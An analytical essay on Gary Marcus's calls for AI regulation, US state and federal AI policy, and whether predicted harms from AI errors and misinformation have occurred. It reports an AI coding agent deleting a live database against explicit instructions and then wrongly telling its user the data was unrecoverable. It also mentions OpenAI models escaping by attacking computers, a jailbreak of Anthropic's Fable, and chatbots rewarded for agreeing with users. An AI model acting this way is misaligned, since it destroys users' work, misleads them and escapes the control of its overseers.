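Marcus kept pressing for a federal law. In May 2024, Politico described him as one of the experts urging Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, to pass sweeping legislation. That September he published *Taming Silicon Valley*, a book that set out a political programme based on his complaints about AI companies. In his interview with Hendrix, he compared the companies to factories that dumped chemicals in rivers and left everyone else to deal with the pollution. A company that releases a deepfake tool, for example, doesn't bear the harm to schoolgirls whose classmates use it to make fake nude pictures of them.

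The comparison supports rules that make companies pay for such harm, which would give them a reason to prevent it. It also made Marcus's case depend less on the weaknesses of neural networks, since a deepfake tool that works perfectly does more of this damage than one that fails. Marcus told Hendrix that employers were using AI to judge job applicants even though no law let outsiders audit it for discrimination. He also wanted companies to list the works they trained on, so that artists could be paid.

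Marcus had become much more suspicious of the companies by then. At the Senate hearing he had vouched for Altman's sincerity, saying it was more apparent when sitting beside him than on television. Sixteen months later he guessed that OpenAI would become a surveillance company. He offered little evidence beyond Altman's investment in a webcam company and OpenAI's appointment of a former head of the National Security Agency to its board.

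In 2025 Marcus thought the immediate danger was that Congress would stop the states from regulating AI while doing nothing itself. He and Katie Fry Hester, a Democratic state senator in Maryland, wrote an article opposing a federal ban on state AI laws and arguing that self-regulation had repeatedly failed. The Senate voted 99 to 1 that summer to remove such a ban from a budget bill. When the White House revived the idea in November, Marcus (2025) called it terrible to block the states when there was no coherent federal response. On 11 December President Trump signed an order directing the Department of Justice to challenge state AI laws.

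The states kept working on AI laws. They had considered more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, according to *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026). Engine, which speaks for start-ups, counted more than 1,500 bills in 45 states the following year in *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), and complained that a company with users in a dozen states could face a dozen sets of obligations. Marcus had described the same problem to the Senate on a larger scale, with 190 countries.

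California, New York and Illinois now have laws for the most powerful models, which cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California gives developers 15 days to report a serious incident. New York gives them 72 hours and has also created an oversight office. The European Union's AI Act also requires incident reports, and OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about the escape of its models in July.

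These laws give the public some of the transparency Marcus asked for, but none of these measures is the full review he wanted, in which outside scientists examine a product and an agency decides whether millions of people may use it. The closest American equivalent is voluntary testing by a federal body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which examines new models before release under agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

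### A test for AI laws

In May 2026 Marcus published *The U.S. has 1,200 AI bills and no good test* in *Fortune* with Jeffrey Sonnenfeld, a professor of management at Yale, and Stephen Henriques. They proposed a way to judge the hundreds of state and federal bills. A legislator, they wrote, should start by replacing "AI" in a bill with "software" and asking whether existing law already covers the harm. If it does, an attorney general can simply issue guidance. For instance, an employer who discriminates breaks the law whether or not a computer chose the applicants.

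If existing law leaves a gap, the legislator should weigh the benefits for public safety and national security against the costs to innovation and competition. A bill that survives should then satisfy four practical conditions:

- It regulates whoever can actually prevent the harm.
- People can't easily get round it by using an unregulated substitute.
- Lawmakers can revise it as the technology changes.
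- The responsible agency is able to enforce it.

Sonnenfeld and colleagues applied the test to mandatory approval of frontier models (the most advanced ones) and concluded that the policy failed. They argued that most harm comes from how people deploy AI, not from the decision to release a model. They also argued that users could switch to open-source alternatives, that no federal agency had the ability to evaluate the models, and that approval would widen the lead of the four or five companies able to afford it. They did favour a narrow approval requirement covering cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

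This is surprising, because the same article credits Marcus with proposing an FDA-like system to the Senate in 2023. The two positions do not flatly contradict each other, since he had proposed reviewing products before mass deployment, not approving every powerful model, and the article allows that someone might devise a better form of approval. But the objections about open-source substitutes and the lack of a capable agency also apply to his plan. He had also told Hawley in 2023 that existing laws did not cover enough, whereas the article finds that many state bills merely duplicate them. In *US AI policy is a clumsy mess*, Marcus said the purpose was less to favour any particular bill than to get lawmakers to ask the right questions.

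A month later, Marcus sounded closer to his 2023 testimony. On 2 June, Trump issued an order encouraging companies to test their models before release. In *The White House’s shambolic AI policy*, Marcus welcomed the order but called it too weak, because companies could ignore it, and too narrow, because it dealt mainly with cybersecurity. He still believed "absolutely" that the government must examine widely deployed models before their release and consider the full range of known risks. That review would be much broader than the one he had endorsed in *Fortune*, though the *Fortune* article was co-written and may have been a compromise.

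Marcus noted that the order covered almost none of the harms alleged in Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, the first such suit by a state. He thought the states had no choice but to sue, though they could do so only after people had been hurt. He was just as unhappy when the government acted forcefully. Soon after the June order, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that led to the at least temporary shutdown of Anthropic's models Fable and Mythos. Marcus said officials had panicked after Amazon showed them that users could jailbreak Fable. He had asked for an agency that could withdraw products, but only under clear standards and after considering the consequences.

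### Amodei's version

Marcus had often criticised Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. He told Hendrix in 2024 that Amodei might be the "worst culprit" in using doomsday talk to distract people from present harms, because Amodei had warned that AGI might kill everyone but done nothing to slow the race towards it. By 2026 Amodei was asking Congress for binding rules. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that he, like Marcus, thought Trump's June order should have made testing mandatory.

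Anthropic's proposal that month would have applied to models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. According to Quartz (2026), it would have covered only developers that earned more than $500 million in AI revenue or spent more than $1 billion on AI research. Independent evaluators would test the models for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, loss of control, and AI that speeds up the development of AI. The government could block or delay a model that failed.

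In November, Amodei went further in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, asking for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators stationed inside the laboratories. Under his proposal, the government could stop risky training, and a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

Amodei and Marcus both want outsiders to test AI before the public gets it, and a government that can block its release. But Amodei's rules start to apply inside the laboratory, where a system that might escape control would first appear, while Marcus's start when a company seeks a mass audience. Anthropic's four categories would not cover a chatbot that invents accusations against a professor or helps a child deceive her parents, and Marcus's review would miss a dangerous model that a company did not release. A government worried about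 both kinds of danger would need parts of each plan.

Congress has moved towards some of these ideas. A bipartisan House bill introduced in July 2026 would require independent audits and incident reports, with duties that depend on the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). In September, Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) described a Senate draft that would also impose a duty of care on AI companies but would override state AI laws. Marcus had opposed such an override when Congress offered nothing in return, an objection that a strong federal law would weaken.

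The value of any such law would depend on its details and on the agency enforcing it. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) pointed out that one proposed framework required testing by CAISI but gave CAISI no power to block a release. If the tests weren't finished by a deadline, the developer could go ahead anyway. An understaffed agency would therefore do little to stop developers, as Blumenthal had predicted in 2023.

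Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's November proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called them "regulatory capture", a danger Marcus had also raised with the Senate. The size thresholds in Anthropic's June plan partly address the charge, because they would exempt small competitors. But Anthropic would still have an interest in what the tests measure, which is a good reason for someone else to write the tests.

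## Have unreliable AI systems done the harm the skeptics predicted?

By the end of 2026, AI errors had caused several kinds of trouble the skeptics expected. Lawyers had cited hundreds of made-up cases in court, and an AI agent had deleted a company's database. Families had blamed chatbots for suicides, though such claims are much harder to establish. But the known damage from errors is small compared with how widely people use AI, and some self-driving cars now appear to be safer than human drivers, even though driving is a standard example of AI's brittleness.

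An AI system's error hurts someone only if the user believes it and acts on it, and nobody corrects the mistake in time. Suppose people ask a chatbot ten million medical questions in a day and it gets 2% of them, or 200,000, wrong. If users believe half of these wrong answers and act on a tenth of the ones they believe, they make 10,000 mistakes. If doctors and pharmacists then catch 90% of those, 1,000 remain. A model with half the error rate would do just as much harm if its users believed every wrong answer.

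These numbers are invented, and for most uses of AI nobody knows the real ones. Researchers have measured how often AI systems make errors far more thoroughly than they have measured what follows an error. The skeptics' warnings depended on both, because the gullibility gap that Marcus and Davis described is a claim about what users fail to notice.

### How often the systems are wrong

The best models rarely fail an easy question on a single try, but they are less dependable over repeated tries and variants of the question. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four close variants, and each model tried them repeatedly. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but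 they averaged 85.8% when they got credit only for being right on every try at every variant.

Small error rates add up over many steps. If a system is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get four answers in a row right about 89% of the time, and twenty in a row only about 54%. An accuracy of 97% may be enough for someone who asks a single question and can check the answer, but it is not enough for a program that has to carry out twenty steps by itself, unless it can catch its own mistakes.

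However, the test doesn't measure how often models fail in ordinary use. Kelly and colleagues deliberately collected questions that models find hard, keeping a question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong at least once in four tries. Errors in visual perception also accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, which matters little to someone who only types questions.

A test of news questions came closer to everyday use. In May and June 2025, the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC and 21 other broadcasters in 18 countries to put 30 common questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports that journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the 2,709 answers they graded.

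The 45% figure includes problems other than inaccuracy. The most common, in 31% of answers, was sourcing, such as a link to an article that did not support the claim. Significant problems with accuracy affected 20%. The results also depended heavily on the question. Leaving sourcing aside, journalists found significant problems in 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake, which kept changing, but in only 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

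The broadcasters are not neutral judges, since they compete with chatbots for their audience, but they also reported that the assistants had improved. In the BBC's own results, the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% in its earlier test to 37%. Over the same period, refusals fell from 3% of questions to 0.5%, even though OpenAI's researchers had argued that admitting ignorance is the best way to avoid inventing things.

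Chatbots have done better in more recent checks, at least on settled facts. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and graded their answers to 22 of them. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports that many answers were reliable and that none repeated the main falsehoods around sensitive subjects such as asylum support. The chatbots did sometimes give outdated figures as current, or describe a rule from one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied everywhere. An outdated answer about benefits could cost someone money, and it is harder to spot than an absurd error such as the claim about porcelain in breast milk.

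Chatbots did worse on rumours. When Full Fact (2026) asked about fake images and false claims circulating online, several models gave misinformation, both before and after Full Fact had published corrections. Jordaan (2026) wrote in *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* that chatbots can also lend some legitimacy to a conspiracy theory by handling the context badly, even when they get the facts right.

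In medicine, a model's accuracy was a poor guide to whether it helped anyone. *Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,298 people in Britain read descriptions of medical problems and said what might be wrong and what they should do. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three language models or to a control group that could use any source. Working alone, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than the control group.

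Users left out symptoms when talking to the model, or did not pick the right suggestion from the several it offered. Small differences in wording could also change the advice. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in similar terms, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. The models included GPT-4o, which is now old, and newer ones may ask better questions. The participants were also only imagining an illness. Still, the experiment tested how people get from a model's answer to a decision, which exam scores don't measure.

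### Imaginary cases in real courts

Invented citations in court filings are the best-documented harm from AI errors. Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. It held about 712 decisions at the end of 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025) and 2,334 by late November 2026 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026).

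Many of the people responsible are not lawyers. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) attributes 64% of its 100 British cases to people representing themselves and 18% to lawyers or law firms, with the rest mixed or unclear. Lee, a barrister, warned that the figures do not show which group makes more mistakes. The collection also includes suspected and disputed cases.

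Most of the penalties are mild. In the decisions that Charlotin listed from late April and early May 2026, people without a lawyer usually got a warning, and many of the lawyers who had to pay owed between $1,000 and $2,500. American courts imposed at least $145,000 in penalties in the first quarter of 2026, according to ComplexDiscovery's *The AI Sanction Wave*, but almost all of it came from a $30,000 fine by a federal appeals court and roughly $110,000 in a single Oregon case. The Oregon judge called that case "a notorious outlier in both degree and volume", according to the ABA Journal.

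Some lawyers made things worse after a court had caught them. Masnick reported in June 2026 that one group of lawyers had replaced a brief containing fake cases with a corrected brief that contained more of them. In Alabama, a federal judge barred a lawyer from practising in the district after finding that he had destroyed evidence of his AI use, according to Mealey's *Lawyer Suspended; Court 'Deeply Troubled' By Conduct In Wake Of AI Questions* (2026).

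Fake citations waste the time and money of the court and the other side, but they don't always change the result. Charlotin said in AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* that some lawyers had won despite them, "because they were right on the merits". Courts are also unusually good at catching this sort of error, because the opposing lawyer can look up whether a cited case exists and has good reason to do so.

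Sometimes even this protection fails. In May 2026 Georgia's highest court vacated a trial court's order in a criminal case that involved invented and misrepresented precedents, and suspended the prosecutor from appearing before it for six months. The database lists both the judge and the prosecutor as having relied on them. In April a Quebec court annulled an arbitrator's award because the arbitrator had relied on authorities that did not exist. These cases are more serious than those in which a careless lawyer is fined, because someone with the power to decide the case acted on the error, though a court later set both decisions aside.

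### Is the problem getting smaller?

Charlotin does not think hallucinations are a major problem for the courts. "I don’t think there are that many cases, all things considered," he told Robert. His count for 2026 fell from 462 cases in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. He attributes the decline mostly to better models and tools. But Lee, who had expected the technology to have largely solved the problem by now, writes that he was wrong.

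The fall may be smaller than it looks. Those four numbers add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from before 2026, but the database held only 712 at the start of that year. If the quarterly figures go by the date of the decision, Charlotin has since found more than 200 older cases, and he will probably find more from the latest quarters too.

A larger difficulty is that nobody knows how many filings people wrote with AI. The count of detected errors fell by about a fifth between the first and third quarters. If the use of AI in filings had doubled in that time, the rate of detected errors would have fallen by about 60%. If judges had become less inclined to write about fake citations, the true error rate might not have fallen at all. Without knowing the number of AI-assisted filings, we can't use the count to judge how reliable the tools are or whether they are improving.

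The kind of error may also be changing. Charlotin's database separates invented cases, false quotations, and real cases that a filing misrepresents. Misrepresented cases are the hardest to catch, because a search will find the case and a reader has to study it to see the mistake. Specialised legal tools, which look up real documents before answering, should invent fewer cases. But they still hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time in a 2025 study cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), and a few lawyers in Charlotin's list had used such tools.

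Some counts also mix errors with other problems. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism found at least 25 court cases in England and Wales in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026). In one, a barrister in a $21 million dispute between oil companies relied on a ruling that an AI had made up. In another, a police officer asked Copilot to turn a mother's interviews into the most tear-jerking victim statement it could. The skeptics predicted cases like the barrister's, but the officer's decision to ask for such a statement had nothing to do with Copilot's reliability.

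### Chatbots and suicide

Marcus predicted at the end of 2022 that a chatbot would contribute to someone's death. Several families have since filed lawsuits alleging that this happened to a relative, but filing a lawsuit does not prove the claim.

In October 2024 Megan Garcia of Florida sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. She alleged that he had become dependent on one of the chatbots. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of her claims go ahead, ruling that they could succeed if her account was true. Character.AI and Google, which she had also sued, agreed to settle in January 2026. The settlement did not determine whether the chatbot had contributed to the boy's death.

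Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the suicide of their 16-year-old son. They alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denied responsibility and said that ChatGPT had urged him to get help more than 100 times. Both accounts could be partly true, since a system that usually gives the right advice can still fail badly in a critical conversation.

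On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a statement saying that ChatGPT's safeguards work best in short exchanges and can become less reliable as a conversation gets longer. This is better evidence than the allegations, because the company had no interest in making its product look worse. It also resembles what Microsoft learned from Bing's long conversations in February 2023. Safeguards that work in short tests but weaken in long conversations are brittle in the skeptics' sense.

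But brittleness explains only part of what the families allege. A chatbot that agrees with its user and keeps him talking may be doing what its training rewarded. The fault would then be in what the company chose to reward, and a more accurate model could have it too.

The number of deaths connected with chatbots would not show how dangerous chatbots are. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of its weekly users, who then numbered about 800 million, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. That is about 1.2 million people. In a group that large, some people would have died whatever the chatbot said, and others may be alive because it persuaded them to call someone. To measure the effect, researchers would need to compare similar people who did and did not use chatbots. A lawsuit can't do that, but it can establish what a company knew and whether it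 took reasonable care.

### Software agents with real access

In 2023 Marcus objected to connecting unreliable models to other software, which was then mostly a plan. AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, now routinely write code, run commands and change files, and some have done damage.

The best-known early case happened in July 2025. Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with an AI agent from Replit. He had told the agent to make no further changes without permission, but it deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives. It then told him that the data could not be restored, but he got it back. Replit's chief executive apologised and said the company would separate live databases from those used for development.

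Marcus's warning fits this case well. The agent was capable enough to build working software but could not be trusted to follow a plain instruction, and it had enough access for its mistake to do damage. The case also shows that the harm depends heavily on whether someone can catch and reverse the mistake. Lemkin lost time and patience, but he kept his records because he noticed the mistake and the old data still existed. An e-mail to a customer or a payment to a stranger would have been much harder to undo.

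The escape of OpenAI's models in July 2026 was a bigger incident, but it is a poor example of mediocre AI, because the models got out by being good at attacking computers. Counting it as an AI accident would not show that unreliable systems had become more dangerous. Nobody publishes how many tasks agents complete without trouble, so there is also no good estimate of how often they go wrong.

### Do people check less as systems improve?

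Altman admitted to the Senate in 2023 that people might use their own judgement less as models got better. This is plausible because few people keep checking something that is nearly always right.

A field experiment supports it. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua had 181 professional recruiters assess job applications with the help of AI recommendations of different quality. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time and effort on the applications, were more likely to accept its choice automatically, and ended up making less accurate assessments than recruiters with the worse AI.

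The experiment doesn't show that better AI always makes people worse off. If an AI is much more accurate than its user, accepting everything it recommends may give better results than checking, because people who check also overrule correct answers. The danger is greatest when a system is good enough that people stop paying attention but still makes mistakes an attentive person would catch. The experiment also predates ChatGPT and tested one kind of decision.

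Office workers describe a similar habit. For *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), Hao-Ping Lee, Advait Sarkar and colleagues asked 319 people for examples of using AI at work. Those with more confidence in the AI for a task reported thinking less critically about it, while those with more confidence in themselves reported thinking more critically. This is only a correlation, and people don't always judge accurately how hard they think. Some may also have been right to think less critically, if they trusted AI mainly with easy tasks.

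Ordinary users seem to do little to check AI answers. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to the links it gives them. BBC research quoted by the EBU found that just over a third of British adults, and almost half of those under 35, completely trust AI to summarise information accurately. A survey by the regulator Ofcom found that about one in five Britons use AI to get news, according to *One in five Britons now using AI to access news* (Ponsford, 2026).

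These surveys support the skeptics' claim that many people trust AI more than it deserves. But none of the figures tracks the same people over time, so they don't show that trust is rising because the systems are improving. Skipping the links is also sensible when little depends on the answer, as when someone mentions the number of World Cup hosts over dinner.

### The self-driving car

In 2019, Marcus and Davis used Tesla's crashes as an example of brittleness. Seven years later, driverless cars are the best evidence against general pessimism about deep learning.

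Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, reported in September 2026 that its cars had been in 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a difference of 841 crashes (Slashdot, *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%*, 2026). Those figures imply about 185 injury crashes, compared with about 1,025 for human drivers. Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, gave the distance as 271 million miles without a driver and added that the gap was wider for crashes involving pedestrians and cyclists.

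Waymo has an obvious interest in this result, which also depends on the human drivers the company chose for comparison. But the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, reached a similar conclusion. Over about 50 million miles, it found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, or 68% fewer for Waymo, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) pointed out that Austin was an exception, so a good average can hide a place where the cars do worse.

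These studies count the miles driven as well as the crashes, and they compare the machine with the human drivers it replaces. The court and suicide cases lack both a total count of uses and a human comparison. The comparison matters because an unreliable system can still be an improvement on human drivers, who are also unreliable, especially when they are drunk or looking at their phones.

Even 271 million miles is too few to show whether self-driving cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers. The US has a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven, so human drivers would have had about three over that distance. The difference between three deaths and one could easily be luck. A system might have far fewer ordinary crashes and still have a rare fault that kills people.

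Waymo's success also doesn't prove Marcus and Davis wrong about Tesla. They were describing a driver-assistance system, and Tesla relies on cameras. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls using several kinds of sensor "indispensable", because cameras alone are not enough. Waymo also limits where its cars drive and has opened new areas gradually. These precautions resemble the engineering that Marcus and Davis asked for when they wrote about backup systems in lifts. Waymo's success suggests that engineers can make a product built on neural networks safe in a limited setting without first giving it a human understanding of the road, which Marcus and Davis had thought much less likely.

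The old weakness reappeared in November 2026. Several Waymo cars drove into a closed construction zone on a California freeway, and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic, Fortune reported that month. A human driver would hardly ever make that second mistake. California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways, and Waymo paused freeway rides across the country.

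Waymo said that nobody was hurt, and its cars kept driving in cities. The closure is evidence that a system with a good safety record can still meet situations it can't handle, but it barely changes the comparison with human drivers. It also shows that a driverless car's failures are easier to notice and stop than a chatbot's. Everyone could see where the cars had gone, and the state had the power to take them off those roads the same week. When a chatbot gives a parent bad advice in a private conversation, usually no one else finds out.

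## Have AI misinformation and misuse been as damaging as predicted?

Nobody has shown that AI changed the result of a national election, but criminals are finding it useful. Researchers who looked for AI's influence on the 2024 elections found little, and in the 2026 American midterms the party that ran most of the AI-made advertising did badly. AI-assisted cyberattacks rose markedly in autumn 2026, and by then the best models could break into a hardened test network without human help.

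### The two predictions

In spring 2023, Marcus predicted that false content would make the 2024 American election a "train wreck". He found it "hard to see" how AI-generated misinformation would not be a major force in the election, Kahn (2023) reported in *Advanced A.I. like ChatGPT, DALL-E, and voice-cloning tech*.

Kahn also interviewed Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, who made nearly the opposite forecast. People had written so much misinformation during recent elections that Meserole doubted language models would make a noticeable difference, and he didn't expect 2024 to look very different from 2016 or 2020. He worried more about cloned voices. In Chicago, a new Twitter account had just posted a fake recording of Paul Vallas, a candidate for mayor, seeming to play down police shootings. Thousands of people saw the post before the account deleted it. Vallas lost the run-off,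 though the recording apparently had little to do with it.

Marcus still held this view in December 2023, when he said in an interview, *AI's 'Fog of War'* (2023), that an effect on the 2024 elections was "a very reasonable expectation". Etzioni, who was about to launch his deepfake detector, told Fortune the same month that he was "completely terrified" and hoped to be proven wrong.

Marcus's prediction about crime was less specific. Relying on Europol's report, he expected more phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money) and other fraud, but he gave no date or amount. We can therefore check only whether such crime has grown and whether AI contributed to it.

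The two dangers depend on different kinds of model, although Marcus blamed mediocre AI for both. Some harms need only low-quality output. Someone who wants to bury a true story under ten thousand false ones can use a bad model, because its mistakes don't spoil the plan. We can call these harms from incompetence, and they include the accidental errors that have troubled courts and patients. Harms from competence grow as models improve. A hacker gets no help from a model that can't write working code, but gets a lot from one that writes it well. A rough way to sort the cases is to ask whether a better model would make the harm much worse.

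### What researchers found in 2024

Kapoor and Narayanan had called the propaganda threat speculative when they criticised the pause letter. They later reviewed 78 uses of AI that *WIRED* had collected from elections around the world. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, they reported that half involved no attempt to deceive. For instance, a Californian candidate with laryngitis openly used a clone of his own voice to talk to voters. For each of the 39 deceptive cases, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated what it would have cost to make a similar fake without AI, by hiring an actor or a video editor, and no estimate exceeded a few hundred dollars.

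Plenty of people deceived voters without AI. Somebody slowed down a recording of Kamala Harris to make her seem to slur her words. In India, an editor cut the word "not" from a speech by the opposition leader Rahul Gandhi so that he seemed to predict his own defeat. Such "cheap fakes" were seven times as common as AI-made content in the misinformation that the News Literacy Project documented during the American election.

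The cost estimates don't fully address Marcus's worry, which was about volume. A few hundred dollars is not much for one fake, but ten thousand fakes at that price would cost millions. A better answer is that the flood of fakes didn't appear. A similar list to *WIRED*'s from the German Marshall Fund has only 133 entries. Both lists surely miss many fakes, especially text, which readers seldom recognise as machine-written, but a flood big enough to wreck an election should have been hard to overlook.

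Researchers in Europe found even less. The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for AI, identified only 16 confirmed viral cases of AI-generated content during the 2024 British general election campaign and 11 in that year's French and European Parliament elections combined, according to IET's *Researchers find no evidence that AI-generated content impacted recent European elections* (2024). Its researchers later found far more in the American campaign, though still a moderate amount, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *How much did AI disrupt the year of elections*. In evidence to the British Parliament, the institute said the effect was small partly because there was little such content and partly because the people who saw deepfakes often already agreed with them, so the deepfakes hardened partisan divisions more than they won over undecided voters.

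The most damaging falsehoods of the American campaign came from people with large followings. Tuquero (2024), in *‘Not the AI election’*, pointed to Donald Trump's claims that Haitian immigrants were eating pets and that illegal immigrants were coming to vote. AI-made pictures of the pets came later, illustrating a story people had already heard. A Russian network hired an actress to say that Harris had injured her in a hit-and-run. Meta reported that AI content about elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1% of all the misinformation fact-checkers had rated on its platforms. The rated misinformation covers every subject and leaves out whatever the fact-checkers never looked at, but the figure is hard to reconcile with predictions of disaster.

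The case closest to Marcus's fears came in January 2024, when voters in New Hampshire received phone calls in which an imitation of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the primary. A street magician from New Orleans made the recording, which he said took him 20 minutes and cost a dollar. The political consultant who hired him faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges, and nobody tried anything comparable again that year.

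The fine may be part of the reason, and Marcus could fairly say that warnings like his helped prevent what he predicted. Sixteen states passed laws on AI in elections, and Meta and OpenAI refused hundreds of thousands of requests for pictures of the candidates. Daniel Schiff, who studies technology policy at Purdue University, told Tuquero that he believed the attention had mattered. But people could still edit a video by hand or hire an actor after a chatbot refused their request, so the refusals probably reduced the number of deepfakes more than the number of lies.

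### Supply, demand and attention

The year before these elections, Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) explained in *Misinformation reloaded?* why a larger supply of falsehoods might not matter much. They named Marcus among the people who feared that AI would flood the public with falsehoods.

Their argument starts from how much misinformation already exists. It is cheap to make and free to read, and most of it goes unnoticed. Someone who wants to read that vaccines are poison can find more than they could ever read. The people who consume a lot of misinformation are a small group, mostly strong partisans or people who distrust institutions, and they already had plenty of it without AI.

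Attention is limited too. If a woman reads fifty posts a day, a million new false posts don't affect her unless some are among those fifty. AI makes posts easier to write, but she doesn't read more of them, and reaching her is about as hard as before. Simon and his colleagues applied similar reasoning to quality. Most people get nearly all their news from a few mainstream outlets, and AI can help those outlets as well. They estimated that AI would have to raise the appeal of misleading content 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable content to shift the balance toward misleading content.

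Even when a message reaches people, it rarely changes how they vote. Simon and Altay's 2025 essay *Don't panic yet* cites an analysis of 40 field experiments in which campaign contact and advertising had, on average, no effect on whom Americans chose in general elections. In another study, about 1.7 million persuadable voters saw an average of 754 political ads over eight months. The ads changed turnout a little, but much less than pundits tend to assume.

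This is a strong case, especially as Simon, Altay and Mercier made most of it before the elections that tested it. They acknowledged that their evidence came mainly from rich democracies with many news outlets, and that AI might do more damage elsewhere. Even an effect close to zero can decide a close race, as Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute pointed out to Kahn. A candidate who won a state by 10,000 votes out of five million would have lost if just over 5,000 people, about one voter in a thousand, had switched to the opponent. The studies of 2024 mostly counted fakes and looked at who shared them, so they could not have detected a shift that small. They are good evidence against the predicted train wreck, but much weaker evidence that AI changed no votes.

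AI also helped campaigns in ways that wouldn't show up in a count of lies. In Indonesia, Prabowo Subianto, a former general accused of human rights abuses, softened his image with a likeable AI-generated cartoon of himself. A party that supported him posted a video in which the dictator Suharto, who died in 2008, endorsed its candidates. NPR noted that Prabowo, once Suharto's son-in-law, won the presidency. Viewers would have known that Suharto was dead, and a cartoonist could have drawn Prabowo without AI.

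Marcus also feared that people would end up believing nothing, and this fear has held up somewhat better. Simon and Altay cited an analysis of studies with more than 194,000 participants in 40 countries, which found that people are good at telling true news from false but err by being too suspicious of true news. Politicians have taken advantage of this suspicion. When CNN reported that Mark Robinson, a candidate for governor of North Carolina, had posted offensive comments on a pornography site, he blamed AI. Trump said that a crowd of Harris supporters was AI-generated, though it was real. Researchers call this the liar's dividend, the benefit liars get when people know that fakes exist.

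The flood and the liar's dividend are both harms from incompetence. A flood depends more on volume than quality, and Robinson needed no AI system, only an audience that had heard of deepfakes. The flood has done little visible damage so far. It is unclear how much damage the liar's dividend has done, because politicians were calling genuine recordings fake before generative AI existed, and their supporters often believed them then too.

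### The 2026 midterms

The 2024 studies cover a period when American campaigns hardly used AI video. The Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that tracks political advertising, detected less than $50,000 of spending on AI-generated ads that year. By early September 2026, the group had counted 164 such ads (*At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle*, Wesleyan Media Project, 2026). By 11 October it had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI, on which campaigns had spent more than $137 million (*Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, Rogelberg, 2026). A count after the election put the total at $187 million and found that 90% of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups (*Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, Deck, 2026).

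These sums measure what campaigns paid to show people the ads, not whether the ads changed anyone's vote. They even fit the argument that distribution is the expensive part. The October figures come to about $620,000 per video, and a campaign can make a short AI video for a tiny fraction of that, so nearly all of the money must have gone to distribution.

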